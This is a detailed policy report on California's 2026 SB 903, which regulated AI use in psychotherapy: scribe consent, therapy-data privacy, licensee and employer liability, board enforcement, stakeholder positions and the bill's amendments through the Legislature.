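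The bill did not require the therapist to ask for consent again at every session, so Rosa's consent would presumably have lasted until she withdrew it or the purpose changed. It would not have covered other patients, so if her husband joined her for couples therapy, the therapist would probably have needed his consent too.

In the sixth session, Rosa begins to talk about her brother, who is in trouble with the police, and asks the therapist to turn off the recording. Under the bill, the therapist would have had to turn it off. The bill set out no procedure for withdrawing consent, but if Rosa could give it aloud, she could presumably withdraw it the same way.

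The bill had no rule on deleting the first five recordings. The therapist made them legally, and nothing in the text suggests that withdrawing consent would have applied to recordings already made.

The first half of the sixth session is a harder case. If the scribe had recorded it but not yet transcribed it, transcribing it would have been a new use of AI without consent, so the therapist probably could not have allowed it. If a transcript already existed, the software could arguably still have drafted a note from it, because the rule covered recording and transcribing but not drafting. I doubt many patients would expect that distinction.

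Rosa could not have required the therapist to erase the finished notes. California requires marriage and family therapists to keep patient records for a set time, according to CAMFT, their professional association, although the law does not specify the format. It would have remained unclear whether the audio is part of that record or only a means of producing it. A careful therapist could have avoided the question by deleting each recording after signing the note and choosing a company that also deleted its copy.

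The bill also did not settle whose decision would have counted if Rosa were 15 and objected to a recording that a parent had agreed to. California lets some minors consent to their own counseling, and the bill accepted consent from the patient "or" a legally authorized representative.

### Patients who refuse

Under Section 4989.83(c), a patient who refused the recording would not have given up "any of their rights to care." Rosa's health plan, for example, could not have used her refusal as a reason to deny treatment it owed her.

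The protection would have been weaker against a therapist in private practice, who can usually choose which new patients to accept. A therapist who accepted only patients willing to use the scribe could have argued that the patients turned away lost no right to care, because they had no right to see that particular therapist. A licensing board could have replied that consent given on those terms is not voluntary. The bill supports both arguments, though the therapist's would be harder to make about a patient already in treatment.

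The April version protected patients who refused "the use of artificial intelligence" in general, but the enrolled text protected only those who refused recording or transcription. It did not cover patients who objected to a clinic's AI triage tool, for example.

### How common AI scribes are, and what can go wrong

In an April 2026 American Psychiatric Association survey, more than a quarter of respondents used AI for notes, so AI note-taking is no longer rare among psychiatrists. But the survey is a poor guide to how many marriage and family therapists or social workers use AI scribes, and people who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it.

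Assembly staff wrote that many note-taking programs meet HIPAA's security and confidentiality standards and are "generally accepted as useful tools." They named two, Mental Note AI and TherapyFuel, but cited no test of either one's accuracy. HIPAA compliance doesn't show that a program's notes are accurate.

A scribe can transcribe a patient's words incorrectly, and missing a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The language model that drafts the note can also leave out something important or add something nobody said. Senate privacy committee staff quoted a 2025 paper in which Lyndsey Hipgrave and colleagues warned of fabricated information and raised concerns about privacy and confidentiality. That paper was about generative AI chatbots in mental health care, not scribes in particular, so it identifies plausible risks but doesn't show how often scribes make these mistakes.

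The therapist is the person most likely to notice an error in the draft, but may not remember the exact words by the time it is ready. Checking the draft against the recording would help. Deleting recordings quickly protects privacy but makes mistakes harder to catch, and SB 903 left therapists to decide how to balance the two.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reported "a few" complaints about AI in therapy over the past year. In one, a therapist allegedly used AI to write notes although the patient had declined to consent. In another, a therapist accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI system. The board estimated that a 5 percent increase in complaints about licensees would mean 150 more a year, which implies a total of about 3,000, of which AI complaints are a tiny share. That share may understate the problem, because patients who don't know their therapist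 is using AI cannot complain about it.

SB 903's consent rule would have covered the first complaint only if the software had recorded or transcribed the session. It would not have covered the second, because pasting text into a chatbot is neither recording nor transcribing, so cases like the second depend on confidentiality law.

### The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act generally bars health care providers, health plans and certain contractors from sharing identifiable medical information without the patient's written authorization, with listed exceptions. Anyone who receives the information under an authorization or one of those exceptions generally needs a new authorization to share it further, according to FindLaw's reproduction of the *California Code, Civil Code*. Providers must also store and dispose of records confidentially,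 and they cannot require patients to waive these protections to receive care. Patients can sue over a negligent disclosure for $1,000 or their actual losses, and anyone who is not a licensed health professional and knowingly obtains or uses the information for financial gain faces a fine of up to $250,000 per violation, according to Health Information & the Law's *violations patient confidentiality medical information*.

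Section 4989.85 of SB 903 would have required any use of AI in therapy records to comply with California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. The April version of the bill mentioned only the act's special rules on requests for outpatient psychotherapy records. The broader wording would have changed little for therapists, because the act already applies to them.

SB 903 might have mattered more for the companies that make AI scribes. The act's definition of a contractor, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers medical groups, physician associations, pharmacy benefit managers and medical service organizations. A software company does not obviously fit, although HIPAA or other parts of the act might still apply to it. SB 903 could have removed some of that doubt by applying the act's requirements to the use of AI in the records, regardless of who made the software.

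The act also covers some apps that have no therapist. A business counts as offering a "mental health digital service" if its app or website collects information about a consumer's mental health, uses it to facilitate mental health services, and "markets itself" as doing so. SB 903's advertising ban would have given companies a reason to argue that the privacy act no longer applied to them. A company that changed "AI therapist" to "wellness companion" to comply with the ban could have argued that it no longer marketed mental health services. That argument might have failed, since facilitating mental health services is broader than providing therapy.

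### The clause on selling therapy data and training AI on it

Taken literally, the second sentence of Section 4989.85 would have prohibited only conduct that was already illegal, though it looks like the bill's strongest privacy protection. It would have barred companies from sharing, selling, storing or training their models on "any data obtained from psychotherapy," but only "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law."

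The clause was originally an unqualified ban. In the April text, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences attached to its analysis for a May meeting, the clause ended after the word "psychotherapy." Senate privacy committee staff presented that version as one of the bill's main privacy protections. Legislators had added the qualifier by June 8.

The original wording was seriously flawed because it forbade any "company or entity" to store data from psychotherapy, which could have stopped a clinic from keeping its own patients' records. It would also have stopped a scribe company from holding a recording long enough for a therapist to check the note. Legislators could have fixed this by removing the word "store" or making an exception for treatment. Instead, they chose a qualifier that also weakened the bans on selling the data and training models on it, which did not have the same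 problem.

The final clause might still have had some effect. A company that misused therapy data in violation of HIPAA would also have violated SB 903, which could have given a state licensing board grounds to act. Because the clause named model training, it could also have prompted clinics to ask scribe companies about it before signing a contract. These gains would have been modest, and the clause would not have banned any currently legal use of the data.

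The largest gap concerns data that no longer identifies anyone. The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act protects only "individually identifiable" information, so a company that properly removed the identifying details from Rosa's transcripts might have been allowed to train a model on them if no other law or contract prevented it. Removing those details properly is difficult because the act also covers information that reveals someone's identity when combined with public sources. Deleting Rosa's name would not be enough if the transcript described her brother's arrest and a local newspaper had reported it.

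Rosa agreed aloud to a recording so that the scribe could draft notes. That would not have authorized the company to sell an identifiable transcript, because the privacy act generally requires written authorization for disclosure. SB 903 could have also required a separate written authorization before a company trained a model on a patient's sessions, even with the names removed, but the enrolled text left that question to other laws.

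## Who would have been responsible, and how the rules would have been enforced

SB 903 would have made therapists responsible for how they use AI, and employers responsible for the AI tools they require or authorize. Licensing boards would have enforced the whole bill. The boards can suspend or revoke a therapist's license, but they have less power over companies that hold no license.

### Therapists and their employers

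Under Section 4989.84(c), licensed professionals who used AI in psychotherapy, triage or screening would have had to use it in a "clinically appropriate" way and comply with the bill. They would also have been responsible for anyone they supervised. The bill counted associates as licensed professionals, so if an associate had let a chatbot treat patients without review, a board could have acted against both the associate and the supervisor.

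Under Section 4989.84(d), an employer that required or authorized an AI tool would have had to deploy it in compliance with the bill and direct its professionals to use it that way. The same duties would have applied to a "contracting entity," so a telehealth company could not have avoided them by hiring therapists as contractors.

The enrolled text on GovBuddy would also have protected professionals from discipline if a violation resulted "solely" from a tool's feature that was outside their control and their employer had "expressly or effectively required" the tool. For example, a clinic might call a tool optional but effectively require it by assigning so many patients that nobody could keep up without it.

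The April version of the bill made professionals responsible for a tool's compliance only if their employer had not chosen it. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the clause rewritten to make people responsible for their own conduct and that of anyone they supervised. The new wording dropped the exception for employer-chosen tools, which could have made a therapist responsible for software that only the employer could change. Legislators must have added the protection from discipline in the last amendments, on August 21, because the July text does not contain it.

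### An example: emotion detection that nobody can turn off

Suppose a clinic requires its therapists to hold video sessions on a platform that labels patients' moods from their faces and saves the labels to their charts. The therapists cannot turn this feature off, and no professional approves the labels. The platform would have broken SB 903's rule against letting AI detect emotions without review and approval.

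The clinic would have been responsible because it deployed the platform. Telling therapists to follow the law would not have been a defense, since the platform gave them no way to do so.

The bill would have protected a therapist whose clinic required her to use the tool. It stated that required use of a tool "shall not be considered a cause of the violation," so a board could not have argued that she helped cause the violation by starting the session.

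The result changes with the details:

| The emotion detection tool | Could a board have disciplined the therapist under SB 903? | Would the clinic have been responsible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required, with no off switch | No | Yes |
| Required, but the therapist left it on when she could have turned it off | Yes | Probably, unless it had told her to turn it off |
| Optional, with no off switch | Yes | Yes |
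| The therapist's own, used without the clinic's permission | Yes | Probably not |

The third row shows a gap between the two clauses. An employer would have been responsible for any tool it authorized, but a therapist would have been protected only if the employer required the tool. A therapist who was offered an optional tool would have had good reason to ask what it did before accepting.

The protection also covered only violations caused by the tool itself. If the platform labeled a patient "calm" and the therapist therefore skipped a suicide assessment, skipping it would have been her own clinical decision. A board could have disciplined her for it under SB 903, and perhaps under the ordinary rules on competent care, which the bill left in place.

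It is less clear who would have acted against the clinic. If a therapist owned it, a board could have disciplined the owner. But a hospital or a large health plan does not hold a therapist's license, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences told its members in August that it was unclear who would have jurisdiction over employers. In the case described in the table's first row, SB 903 would therefore have protected the therapist without clearly making any agency responsible for acting against the clinic.

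### What the boards could have done

Section 4989.86 would have given jurisdiction over violations to the "appropriate" health care licensing board or enforcement agency. A board could have disciplined a licensed professional through its normal process. It could also have sought a court order under Section 125.5 of the Business and Professions Code, which is not limited to license holders.

To get a court order stopping a violation, a board first needs the approval of the Director of the Department of Consumer Affairs. It then files a petition in the superior court of the county where the violation has occurred or is about to occur. Such orders would have been the bill's most useful tool against a company that advertised a companion chatbot as a therapist, but they do not include fines for past violations.

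SB 903 set no fine of its own, unlike the Illinois and Nevada laws. The January version would have let the Department of Consumer Affairs impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances, after offering a hearing. In April, legislators removed the penalty and gave enforcement to the boards. The struck-out text appears in the copy of the bill attached to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' May analysis.

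The enrolled text mentions crime only in its closing section and in the digest by the Legislature's lawyers, which states that the bill would expand "existing crimes." This probably refers to the misdemeanor in the medical confidentiality act, because the statement first appeared in April, when legislators amended the bill to refer to that act. A therapist who let AI perform triage without approval would probably not have committed a new crime under SB 903.

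The bill also gave patients no express right to sue. SB 243, Padilla's 2025 law on companion chatbots, lets people harmed by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under SB 903, a patient's main option would have been to complain to a board, though a patient suing for malpractice might have cited a violation as evidence of careless treatment.

Section 4989.86 preserved the boards' other existing remedies and let them adopt rules to implement the bill. It did not require the boards to agree. The Board of Psychology could have decided that a professional must approve every chatbot message, while the Board of Behavioral Sciences required less. A clinic that employed both professions would then have had to meet two standards.

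### Companies that hold no license

The boards already have some powers over people who practice without a license. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, unlicensed practice is an infraction punishable by a fine, and the board's executive officer can also issue a citation with a fine of up to $5,000. If someone advertises professional services without a license, a board can order them to stop and to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement, though disconnecting a number would have little effect on an app.

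The hospital and medical associations told legislators that licensing laws already prohibit psychotherapy delivered by AI. The Medical Board of California similarly holds that only a licensed "natural person" may practice medicine. If they are right, a licensing board could already cite an AI therapy company or take it to court.

But to apply these laws to a chatbot, a board must show that a company practiced a licensed profession or advertised that it did. The company can reply that its software only offers support or information. SB 903 would have simplified some of these cases, because a board could have won by proving that the product was a companion chatbot and that the company had presented it as therapy. The $5,000 fine might not have applied, though, because it is for unlicensed practice and the new ban was on advertising.

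There is little sign that the Board of Behavioral Sciences had been pursuing chatbot companies. The three AI complaints it described to its members were all about therapists. The Medical Board of California also seems to have thought of SB 903 mainly as a law to enforce against licensees. In May, its staff praised the bill for clarifying that each board could enforce it against "their licensees," although the bill's text covers violations by anyone.

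Some companies might also not have clearly fallen under any one board, such as one whose app offers to treat anxiety without claiming to be a psychologist, physician or family therapist. Under the enrolled text, the Director of the Department of Consumer Affairs, or a designee, would have chosen the board or agency whenever jurisdiction was unclear.

Letting the director assign cases would have prevented four boards from each waiting for another to act, but it would not have given the chosen board more staff or stronger powers. It might not have solved the problem of large employers either, because the bill did not define "enforcement agency." The director could presumably have assigned a case about a hospital to one of the department's own boards, but it is doubtful that the clause allowed assigning work to a regulator outside the department.

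The Attorney General could have been a stronger enforcer. Section 4989.86 does not mention the Attorney General, but California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General sue businesses over unlawful or deceptive practices and seek up to $2,500 for each violation. A breach of SB 903 could have counted as an unlawful practice. For a company with thousands of customers, these penalties could have added up to far more than a single citation. Customers who lose money to an unlawful practice can also sue under that law, mainly to get their money back, so some private suits could still have been possible even though SB 903 did not expressly allow them.

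### What enforcement would have cost

The Senate Committee on Appropriations expected costs for handling complaints and one-time costs for boards that wrote new rules. The money would have come from the boards' special funds, not the state's General Fund. None of the fiscal estimates gave a total.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences gave the most specific estimate, asking for one permanent half-time analyst to handle the 150 additional complaints a year it thought possible. A half-time employee works about 1,040 hours a year, or roughly seven hours per complaint. That may be enough to find out whether a therapist obtained consent for a recording, but it seems very little for working out how a company's software makes decisions. The board said it could not fully estimate the cost of cases about employers or unclear jurisdiction.

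The Medical Board of California expected only minor costs that it could absorb, but it warned of "possible major litigation costs" if it sought an injunction. Injunctions, the bill's main power against unlicensed companies, were therefore also the most likely to strain a board's budget. Without a fine to deter companies in advance, the boards would have had to rely on injunctions more.

### What the two boards wanted changed

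The Board of Behavioral Sciences took a "support if amended" position on May 8. The board said it "strongly supports" clear guardrails but wanted amendments to make the bill easier to interpret and enforce, in a comment that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses passed on to senators. It sent Padilla's office and the sponsors six requests and two optional suggestions.

| What the board asked for | Result in the enrolled text |
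| --- | --- |
| Count educational psychologists and social work interns as licensed professionals | Added |
| Require a professional to review AI analysis of patient data, and consider requiring it for other support tasks | Added for data analysis only |
| State plainly what AI may and may not do | Rewritten to the staff's satisfaction |
| Clarify whether consent covers more than recording and transcribing | Clarified, in the staff's view |
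| Explain which board has jurisdiction when it is unclear | Added: the director decides |
| Require written consent | Not added |
| Optional: match the board's own proposed definition of religious counseling | Not added |
| Optional: consider expressly allowing apps that practice therapy skills | Not added |

Legislators had dealt with most of the list by July. In August, the board's staff still listed jurisdiction as an unaddressed concern, so the August 21 amendments must have added the clause on the director. Those amendments did not require written consent, the only firm request that the Legislature left entirely unmet.

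The Medical Board of California was neutral, and neither of its analyses explains why. In the May analysis, staff liked the consent requirement and the principle that only licensed people should provide psychotherapy. They thought the ban on detecting emotions was unclear and possibly unnecessary, and doubted that enough time had passed to judge the Illinois law that SB 903 followed. They recommended no position and left the members to decide whether the bill struck "an appropriate balance."

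Staff also objected that the definition of psychotherapy services was broad enough to include prescribing medication. They suggested a definition from the American Psychological Association that centers on communication between a professional and a patient. Staff added that members could ask legislators to exclude physicians altogether if they thought the bill did not suit medicine.

The later amendments only partly met these concerns. They would have let AI detect emotions if a professional reviewed and approved the result, which made that rule less strict but no clearer. They also slightly narrowed the definition of psychotherapy services, but it still covered any service provided to treat a mental health disorder. A psychiatrist who used AI to suggest an antidepressant dose would therefore have been subject to SB 903, even if the software had nothing to do with talk therapy.

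## Who supported and opposed the bill, and why

Therapists' associations, a health workers' union and many treatment providers supported SB 903, while technology, business, telehealth, hospital and doctors' groups opposed it. But by July every listed opponent was "oppose unless amended," meaning that it would drop its opposition if legislators made the changes it wanted. In the letters that legislative staff quoted, opponents objected mostly to the bill's rules on how clinics could use AI, and none defended advertising chatbots as therapists.

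### How the lists changed

The opposition grew from four organizations to seven. When the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development heard the bill on April 13, the opponents were TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the telehealth company Teladoc Health, and ATA Action, a telehealth trade group. The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, joined within a week. TimelyCare, another telehealth company, is on the list of opponents that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for the July 1 hearing. That list has eight entries, but two are the Chamber of Commerce under different names.

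Support probably didn't fall over the same period, although the list of supporters got shorter. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 36 supporters in May, and the July list has 20, counting an apparent duplicate once. Of the 23 names that disappeared, 20 are in the Medical Board of California's August analysis, so most of those groups probably just hadn't written to the Assembly committee. The July list also has new supporters, including associations of school counselors and school psychologists, the county behavioral health directors, and the advocacy group Mental Health America of California.

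The California Psychological Association co-sponsored the bill, and the California Board of Psychology, a state licensing board, supported it. The April 13 and May analyses wrongly list the board as a co-sponsor, but elsewhere both identify the association as the co-sponsor.

### The sponsors' case

In a joint letter quoted by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, the California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists argued that AI cannot be legally or ethically accountable for a patient's care the way a clinician is. They also argued that it cannot reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians learn to notice. The accountability argument would hold however good the models became, but the claim about crises depends on how well they perform, and the best-known tests supporting it used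 models from 2025 or earlier.

In July the two associations told the Assembly committee that the bill would stop anyone from "providing" psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. The June version before the committee no longer contained that restriction.

When the bill passed, Joy Alafia, who directs the marriage and family therapists' association, said in a statement published by Senator Steve Padilla's office that clients trust the human they are talking to. She said a chatbot, in contrast, may worsen a psychotic episode or "simply provide validation" instead of therapeutic guidance.

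The California Behavioral Health Association, which represents agencies that employ thousands of behavioral health professionals, supported SB 903. Its chief executive, Le Ondra Clark Harvey, told lawmakers that the difference between a licensed clinician and an automated response "can be life altering," according to CalMatters. She also praised the bill for allowing technology that helps those professionals. The bill would have made employers responsible for the AI tools they required or authorized, so the association's support is some evidence that employers considered the rules acceptable.

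The National Union of Healthcare Workers supported the bill because it wanted to keep people in charge of decisions that clinics increasingly leave to software, especially at intake. Benjamin Eichert, the union's director of public policy, said that every high-stakes use of AI requires "meaningful human oversight." The union's complaint against Kaiser had the same aim.

Padilla's office also cited an American Psychiatric Association survey in which 80 percent of members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. This finding supports caution, but it is also a problem for SB 903, which relied on those professionals to approve AI's work without requiring them to have any training in it.

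### What the opponents wanted

Teladoc Health argued in April that licensed professionals should decide which tools suit their patients. It said that clinics had used automated intake systems for years, and that the bill would also restrict guided check-ins such as an AI-powered journal. It also pointed out a conflict with SB 243, Padilla's own 2025 law, which requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal thoughts. A chatbot can hardly do that without detecting a mental state, which the April version of SB 903 prohibited. The July amendments allowed detection with a professional's approval, but this only partly resolves the conflict because a crisis response can't wait for approval.

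TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce called the April version "far from workable middle ground." They said it would effectively prohibit guided journaling, goal tracking and similar exercises between sessions, even when a clinician remained fully responsible for the patient.

In April, the hospital and medical associations objected that vague definitions would leave clinicians unsure which tools were legal, and that paperwork about AI would take time from patients and add to burnout. In a June 9 letter to the Assembly Business and Professions Committee, they thanked Padilla and the sponsors for their amendments and mentioned only "a couple of remaining concerns." ATA Action (2026) wrote to the committee the same day that it was "broadly supportive of the intent" of the bill, although it still opposed the text.

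Legislators dealt with most of the objections at least in part:

| Objection | Who raised it | Enrolled text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear which clinicians the bill covered | Hospital and medical associations | Lists 18 categories |
| No allowance for research | Hospital and medical associations | Exempts some academic and nonprofit research |
| Ban on training AI with therapy data | TechNet, Chamber of Commerce | Bans only what other laws already prohibit |
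| No exception for FDA-approved chatbots | ATA Action | Has an exception for talking with patients |
| Ban on detecting emotions | Teladoc Health, ATA Action | Allows it with a professional's approval |
| Limits on AI triage and screening | Teladoc Health, hospital and medical associations | Allows it with approval, and some questionnaires without |
| Limits on journaling and check-ins between sessions | Teladoc Health, ATA Action, TechNet, Chamber of Commerce | Does not mention them |
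| Overlap with existing licensing laws | Hospital and medical associations | Keeps the section they objected to |

TechNet still opposed the bill in August, after the July amendments. The Medical Board's August analysis also lists the other six as opponents, but its summary of their arguments closely follows the hospital and medical associations' June letter, which was written before the amendments. Some of the six may have softened their opposition by August.

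### The large AI developers

The lists of supporters and opponents from April through August do not include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic or Character.AI. They also do not include Wysa or the other products that the sponsors called "AI Therapists". The technology companies that opposed the bill under their own names, Teladoc Health and TimelyCare, sell access to human clinicians.

A developer may have relied on TechNet to speak for it, but a trade group's letter does not show what any one member thought. OpenAI also had fairly little at stake, since the bill probably would not have affected most ordinary use of ChatGPT. Character.AI had more to lose because its users could talk to characters that presented themselves as psychologists, and its absence from the lists does not mean it approved of the bill.

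### Whether review would have delayed care

Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California, told CalMatters that SB 903 would create a "clinician bottleneck" at intake, where AI could otherwise get people into treatment sooner. He said this while the July version was pending. The enrolled text exempted questionnaires and scheduling, which addresses part of his objection, but a clinic would still have needed a professional's approval when AI judged how urgent a case was or what kind of care the patient needed.

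That approval need not take long. A clinician who spent five minutes checking each recommendation could check 12 patients an hour, whereas interviewing those patients for 45 minutes each would take nine hours. A clinic that already interviews every new patient could still have saved a lot of time with AI. Only a clinic that wanted no clinician involved in intake would have faced a new bottleneck. Faster screening does little for patients if they are waiting for a therapist with an open appointment.

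The access argument is stronger for treatment than for intake. Someone who can't find a therapist may have to choose between a chatbot and no treatment, and the Therabot trial suggests that a closely supervised chatbot can be considerably better than staying on a waiting list. SB 903 would have put the greatest burden on clinics that wanted to offer one, while leaving people free to confide in ChatGPT without supervision. Some patients might have ended up using a less safe, unsupervised chatbot because supervised ones were too expensive for clinics to run.

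The sponsors' best reply is that supervision made Therabot safe enough to test. A clinic that could offer a chatbot without review would have a financial reason to cut supervision first, and patients could not easily tell. This is a good argument for requiring oversight, but not necessarily for requiring approval of every message before the patient sees it, which a cautious clinic might have concluded SB 903 required.

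### Patients' safety and therapists' jobs

Padilla and his supporters openly said that they wanted to protect licensed professionals from being displaced, so it is fair to ask whether the bill served patients or the people who treat them. Three of the four sponsors represent therapists or other health workers. Requiring licensed professionals to approve AI's work guarantees them work that patients or their insurers would eventually pay for.

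But SB 903 was poorly suited to protecting a profession's market. It exempted peer support and religious counseling, which people may use instead of therapy, and it left general-purpose chatbots available for free. It also let therapists use AI for notes and billing, which could help each of them see more patients. The bill's supporters included the state PTA, the privacy group Oakland Privacy and the behavioral health agencies. Those agencies might have saved money by replacing staff with software.

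The shortage of therapists also weakens the argument that AI would take their jobs. If California needs tens of thousands more therapists, AI could provide a good deal of therapy and still leave human therapists with enough patients. AI could more plausibly replace workers on particular tasks. A health plan that automates intake may need fewer people to do it, even if its therapists are fully booked, and the union concentrated its campaign on intake.

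The opponents also had financial interests, since telehealth companies can treat more patients with the same staff if software does more of the work. Both sides' interests are a reason to check their factual claims, but they don't settle whether a triage tool needs human review. The evidence on that question is limited. The union's example of AI recommending the wrong treatment came without details, and the excerpts staff quoted from the opponents' letters include no error rates for the tools the opponents defended.

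### State rules and FDA review

ATA Action wanted clinicians to be able to prescribe digital treatments that the FDA had cleared. In April it complained that legislators had removed an exception for FDA-approved chatbots. The April text instead exempted tools consistent with FDA guidance on "low-risk general wellness products or clinical support software." This was a strange substitution, because the FDA generally does not review low-risk wellness products. The June version restored an exception for approved products.

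The case for leaving these decisions to the FDA is that it examines the evidence for a particular product and condition. SB 903 would have imposed the same review requirement on any chatbot the FDA had not cleared, whether it had several good trials behind it or had never been tested. State legislators are also poorly placed to keep revising a list of permitted functions as the technology changes.

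Woebot's history shows a weakness in that argument. Assembly staff attributed the 2025 closure of its consumer app partly to difficulties with FDA marketing authorization and partly to competition from language models such as ChatGPT. If they are right, a cautious, scripted product struggled with device review while its users could switch to a general-purpose chatbot that had never been reviewed. SB 903 could have made this problem worse by giving FDA clearance even more weight when no mental health chatbot had it.

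The sponsors could also answer that FDA review and licensing serve different purposes. The FDA can decide that a chatbot is safe and effective enough to sell, but it doesn't monitor whether an individual patient stops responding to treatment. A licensed professional has a duty to do so, and a board can discipline one who neglects it. SB 903 let FDA-cleared chatbots talk to patients without a professional's review, so the sponsors gave up this protection for those chatbots and in the end accepted some of ATA Action's argument.

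### A ban on labels

A possible objection to SB 903's advertising ban is that it would have changed what companies call their products but not how people use them. People use general-purpose chatbots because they are mostly free, always available and don't involve an insurance company, and those advantages don't depend on calling the chatbot a "therapist." According to CalMatters, some companies already call their specialized apps "AI coaches," a label the ban might not have covered.

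Alafia's point about trust is the best answer. A person who thinks they have found a therapist may expect confidentiality and clinical training, and may stop looking for a human therapist. The label would matter most to people who are deciding where to get help, even if it made no difference to those who already confide in ChatGPT. This is plausible, but the letters that staff quoted contain no evidence that changing a chatbot's label changes how people use it. The ban would have done users little harm, since they could still have used the chatbot.

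### AI between therapy sessions

Some clinicians want AI to help patients between sessions without replacing their therapist. Stephanie Levitt, a licensed therapist who co-founded a platform called AI Powered Therapist, described this as the platform's purpose in an interview for *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits*, a report for the television station KYMA (Vargas, 2026). The platform's tools help users work through worrying thoughts, for example by interpreting a stressful text message, and it has guidelines for recognizing when someone may need more help.

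Levitt agrees with the sponsors that software should not replace a therapist, but her product resembles the journals and check-ins that the opponents wanted to protect. Assembly staff cited one study in favor of this use, a service evaluation among health care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, people were three times as likely to complete therapy sessions when they used Wysa's AI tools in between. Such evaluations usually do not assign people to groups at random, so the people who used the tools may have been more motivated to begin with.

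If a therapist gave Levitt's platform to a patient as part of treatment, its advice about a worrying thought could have counted as psychotherapeutic communication under SB 903 and needed a professional's approval. That requirement would have been harder to apply if the patient found the platform online, but the name "AI Powered Therapist" might have been a problem. It could mean a human therapist who uses AI or an AI that acts as the therapist. If the platform is a companion chatbot, a licensing board could have chosen the second reading, and the advertising ban had no exception for products created by licensed therapists.

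## Passage through the Legislature and the governor's veto

In ten roll calls between April and August 2026, legislators cast 230 votes for SB 903 and two against. But they changed the bill so much that the Senate in May and the Assembly in August voted on quite different rules.

### From introduction to final passage

Padilla introduced the bill on January 21. His co-authors were Senator Susan Rubio and Assemblymembers Dawn Addis, Josh Lowenthal and Gail Pellerin. All five are Democrats, but all 40 senators, including the Republicans, voted for the bill at the end.

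Padilla amended the bill on April 7, six days before its first hearing, so no committee voted on the January text. The table lists votes from LegiScan's record and adds which version of the bill each vote was on. It leaves out the 7–0 vote in May that placed the bill on the Senate's suspense file.

| Date | Body | Vote | Version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 13 | Senate Business, Professions and Economic Development Committee | 11–0 | April 7 |
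| April 20 | Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 | April 7 |
| May 14 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 | April 7 |
| May 19 | Full Senate | 39–0 | April 7 |
| June 16 | Assembly Business and Professions Committee | 17–0 | June 8 |
| July 1 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 14–1 | June 8, with the changes made on July 2 |
| August 13 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–0 | July 2 |
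| August 30 | Full Assembly | 74–1 | August 21 |
| August 31 | Full Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 40–0 | August 21 |

The Assembly passed the bill 74–1, with four members absent, according to the official record. Senator Steve Padilla's office reported the vote as 71–4 in a press release when the bill passed, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk* repeats that figure. The office may have used an early count and mistaken the absences for votes against the bill.

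The only divided vote was a procedural one on August 21, when the Assembly agreed, 55–17, to suspend one of its rules on floor amendments so that it could change the bill after the committees had finished with it. Few of the 17 who voted no could have objected to the bill itself, because only one member voted against it nine days later.

### What each round of amendments changed

Padilla made the first two rounds of amendments, in April and June. The Assembly privacy committee made the third, and the Assembly made the last on the floor on August 21. The Senate could only accept or reject the Assembly's changes on August 31, so the enrolled text is the same as the August 21 version.

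| Subject | April 7 | June 8 | July 2 | August 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offering therapy | Only licensed professionals may | Nobody may advertise a companion chatbot as therapy | Same, with SB 243's definition of the term | Same |
| Who must keep AI from the restricted acts | Licensed professionals | Licensed professionals | Any person or organization | Same |
| Detecting emotions | Banned | Banned | Allowed with a professional's approval | Same |
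| Tools covered by FDA rules | Exempts low-risk wellness and support tools | Exempts cleared tools from the whole bill | Lets cleared tools talk with patients without review | Same |
| Companies' use of therapy data | No sharing, selling, storing or training | Bans only what other laws prohibit | Same | Same |
| Tools the employer chose | Professional not responsible | Same | Exception removed | No discipline if the employer required the tool |
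| Unclear jurisdiction | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Director of Consumer Affairs decides |

The January version had two main rules. Only licensed professionals could provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, and professionals who used AI on recorded sessions needed the patient's consent. In April, Padilla kept the licensing rule and extended the consent rule to everyone, and to triage as well as therapy. He also replaced the state's civil penalties with enforcement by the licensing boards.

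The Senate passed the April version. Staff of the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development summarized it as a ban on psychotherapy services "unless conducted by a licensed health care professional." That description stayed in use long after the rule was removed from the bill.

The April wording barred companies from letting software treat people without a licensed professional, whatever they called the product. The June amendments removed that rule. The new wording applied only to companion chatbots, and only to advertising them or claiming to offer therapy through them. This was the most important change in the bill's history, and it isn't clear who asked for it.

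Some of the other June changes are easier to trace. The hospital and medical associations, which had asked for a clearer scope and an allowance for research, thanked Padilla the day after he amended the bill. ATA Action got the exception it wanted for FDA-approved chatbots.

For a few weeks, the bill had a large gap in its coverage. The official digests of each version, in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database, describe the June limits on therapeutic decisions and emotion detection as rules for "a licensed professional." A company that employed no licensed professionals could have argued that those limits did not apply to it, and the bill no longer included the ban on unlicensed therapy that might have applied instead.

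The July amendments closed the gap by applying the limits to any "individual, corporation, or entity." They came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff had proposed a rewrite in their analysis. The same amendments also loosened the limits by letting AI perform all the restricted acts if a licensed professional reviewed and approved them.

The August amendments added the exemptions for questionnaires, scheduling and referrals, the protection for professionals whose employers require a faulty tool, and the clause on unclear jurisdiction that the Board of Behavioral Sciences had requested. The questionnaire exemption partly addresses telehealth companies' and hospitals' complaints about intake, but that does not prove they requested it. The official digest did not change between July and August and mentions none of these additions, so anyone who relied on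 it would have thought the bill stricter on screening than it was.

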